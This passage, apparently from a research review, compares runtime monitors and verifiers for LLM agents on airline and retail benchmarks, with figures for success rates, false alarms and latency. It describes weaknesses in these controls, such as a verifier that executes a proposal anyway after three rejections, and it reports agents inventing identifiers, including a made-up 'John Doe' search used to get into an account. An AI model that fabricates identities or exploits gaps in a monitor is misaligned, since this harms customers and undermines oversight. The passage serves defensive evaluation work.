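*POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions can restore the state before it. Cancelling a flight booking may not be reversible, because the airline may have sold the seat to somebody else. In that case, the agent can only compensate the passenger, perhaps with a seat on a later flight.

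Database engineers use the saga pattern to handle failures partway through a long transaction. They pair each step with a compensating step and, after a failure, run the compensating steps in reverse order. SagaLLM applies this pattern to LLM agents, but according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), it relies on a language model to find the compensating tools and their inputs, and the model can make these up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

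Compensating steps need permission too. *Agent libOS* (2026) would require separate authorisation for each one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that permits an action also permits its compensation if the action's condition later becomes false. This makes the agent less likely to get stuck halfway, but the implied permission could conflict with a prohibition such as F2.

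Undoing an action leaves the original action in the trace. If the agent restores booking 17, O1 as written still requires a refund, because the trace contains a cancellation with no refund after it. The airline would have to change O1 so that restoring the booking also satisfies it. If the agent had cancelled without checking, restoring the booking might help the passenger, but the trace would still violate F1.

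If the payment service stops responding, the agent may not know whether the refund went through, and so whether there is anything to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an HTTP error alone doesn't prove that an action had no effect. The monitor built by Sankar and colleagues therefore marks a single-use action as used before the tool runs, and keeps it marked that way while the outcome is unknown. This would prevent the airline from paying the refund twice, but somebody would still have to find out whether the first payment went through.

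#### Asking a person

A supervisor can look into the fraud alert, which the monitor can't do, but might answer too late. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one action, its arguments and the current state, and let the agent use it only once. If supervisors could release any blocked call, including one that F1 forbids, the guarantee would depend on their judgement.

### The verifier tax

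Researchers disagree about how much blocking reduces the number of tasks agents complete. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent designs on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. The plain agent called its tools directly. Triad added a planner and a verifier that checked each action, and Triad-Safety also gave the verifier the domain's safety rules. In each run, one language model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, played every role. Each task was run three times with each design and model, for a total of 2,970 runs.

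A run was successful if it ended with the right data in the database. It was a safe success if an audit script also found no broken safety rule. The table gives the percentage of successes, followed by the percentage of safe successes:

| Model and domain | Plain agent | Triad | Triad-Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
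| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent. After a block, agents seldom completed the task.

Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as finding that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings. They give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study that nobody has replicated. Agents without a verifier also had almost no safe successes, and adding one hardly changed the overall success rate, so the summary could mislead readers into thinking that blocking ruined the tasks. The overhead that Sah and colleagues measured was mainly extra computation.

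The 94% figure also needs care, because the verifier can't have stopped 94% of everything the audit counted as a violation. The figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where the audit found an invented or unsupported identifier in 93.7% of runs. Even if every run by the plain agent contained one, about nine in ten of the runs with a verifier must have too.

The verifier's instructions may explain some of this, because they required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for an invented "John Doe" and got into an account. A verifier following those instructions would have approved that search.

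The design also can't give the kind of guarantee that a blocking monitor can, because the verifier is a language model and the system carries out the last proposal anyway after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 runs, but an attacker could try to cause it.

### Checks that raised the success rate

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that blocking can increase the number of completed tasks. Four short checks, written in ordinary code, read the database before the agent changed anything. They tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read the record it was about to change.

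On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the checks raised the success rate of a GPT-4o mini agent from 29.6% to 42.0% over five runs per task. Repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent's chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task also rose, from 8% to 26%.

The benchmark's airline tools carry out many forbidden changes. In 78% of the unguarded agent's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2, a stronger agent, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test that was run only once.

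The checks varied a lot in quality:

| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| record read before a change | 90 | 70 |
| baggage rules | 42 | 2 |
| number of passengers unchanged | 9 | 9 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation check. In a test with a fifth check added, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate by only 2 points, while removing any of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. So even a check that makes no mistakes can lower the success rate, as the passenger-number check apparently did.

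In one task, the agent hit the same block repeatedly and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which checks fired. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected calls. The airline checks were written and tested on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. If a check crashes, the system lets the call through, so the guarantee covers only checks that run without errors.

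### How both results can be right

Both studies count a task as successful if the final database matches the one a correct agent would have left. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test. If a passenger asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, the correct final database is often the original one. Blocking the cancellation can then turn a failure into a success, even if the agent does nothing useful afterwards.

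Such tasks are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. Every agent that Sah and colleagues tested on the airline tasks scored lower than the agent that does nothing. The 38% may not apply exactly to the corrected tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, but the scoring works the same way.

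What the agent has to do after a block depends on why the call was blocked. If the call should never happen, the agent only has to avoid making it. If the call is right but comes too early, the agent has to complete the missing step and try again, which the tested agents did poorly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes checks before an action as turning silent, unrecoverable errors into clean failures that an agent can recover from. The checks raise the success rate only if the agent does recover or the task needed no action.

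Sankar and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. When it returned reasons for blocking calls, their monitor raised success by 2.4 points on airline tasks and 2.5 on telecom tasks, but lowered it by 7.9 points on retail tasks, where doing nothing is rarely right. Part of the retail loss may have another cause, since 158 of the blocked calls broke a retail rule that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy.

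Sah and colleagues also judged safety more strictly than Reddy and colleagues did. They counted an agent as unsafe if it invented an identifier, even if it left the right data in the database, whereas Reddy and colleagues counted such an agent as successful.

Blocking can reduce success on ordinary tasks much more if the rules leave out permissions that the agent needs. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let their agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, where ordinary tasks rarely require changing data, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

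### Delays and false alarms in AEGIS

A check in ordinary code takes far less time than another call to a language model. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a monitor that works with 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns, and applies the operator's rules. Risky calls wait up to five minutes for a person to review them, and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

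Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes at least a second to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. AEGIS flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and blocked all 48 attacks in the test.

These are small samples. If the 500 calls were a random sample of the agent's work, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.4% and 2.6%. The researchers compiled the 48 attacks from documented techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well AEGIS would stop new ones. AEGIS also can't stop calls that bypass the software it monitors.

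### How false alarms add up

Even a low rate of false alarms per call can disrupt many long tasks. Let q be the probability that the monitor flags a harmless call. If false alarms are independent of one another, the probability of at least one in a task with n harmless calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1.2%, this gives:

| Harmless calls in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
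| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 11.4% |
| 20 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 70.1% |

To keep the chance of at least one false alarm below 5% in a task with 50 calls, the airline would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand calls. This formula doesn't apply to the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, because its rates for general rules firing on benign runs are already per run.

The independence assumption is doubtful for AEGIS. All six false alarms came from the same pattern, which flags legitimate database queries containing "OR" as attacks. This alarm could therefore occur anywhere from never, for an agent that doesn't query databases, to in nearly every task, for one that writes many such queries. If each call has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm but we don't know how the alarms cluster, the chance of at least one in 50 calls could be anywhere from 1.2% to 60%.

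Clustering also makes retries less useful. If the agent rewrites the query but keeps the "OR", the monitor will probably flag it again. But Yuan and colleagues note that an operator can make an exception for a particular tool, so one correction could remove many false alarms.

The average number of false alarms is n × q, whether or not the alarms are independent. An airline with 10,000 sessions a day and 20 harmless calls in each would get about 2,400 false alarms a day at AEGIS's measured rate. At one minute each, reviewing them would take a supervisor about 40 hours of work a day.
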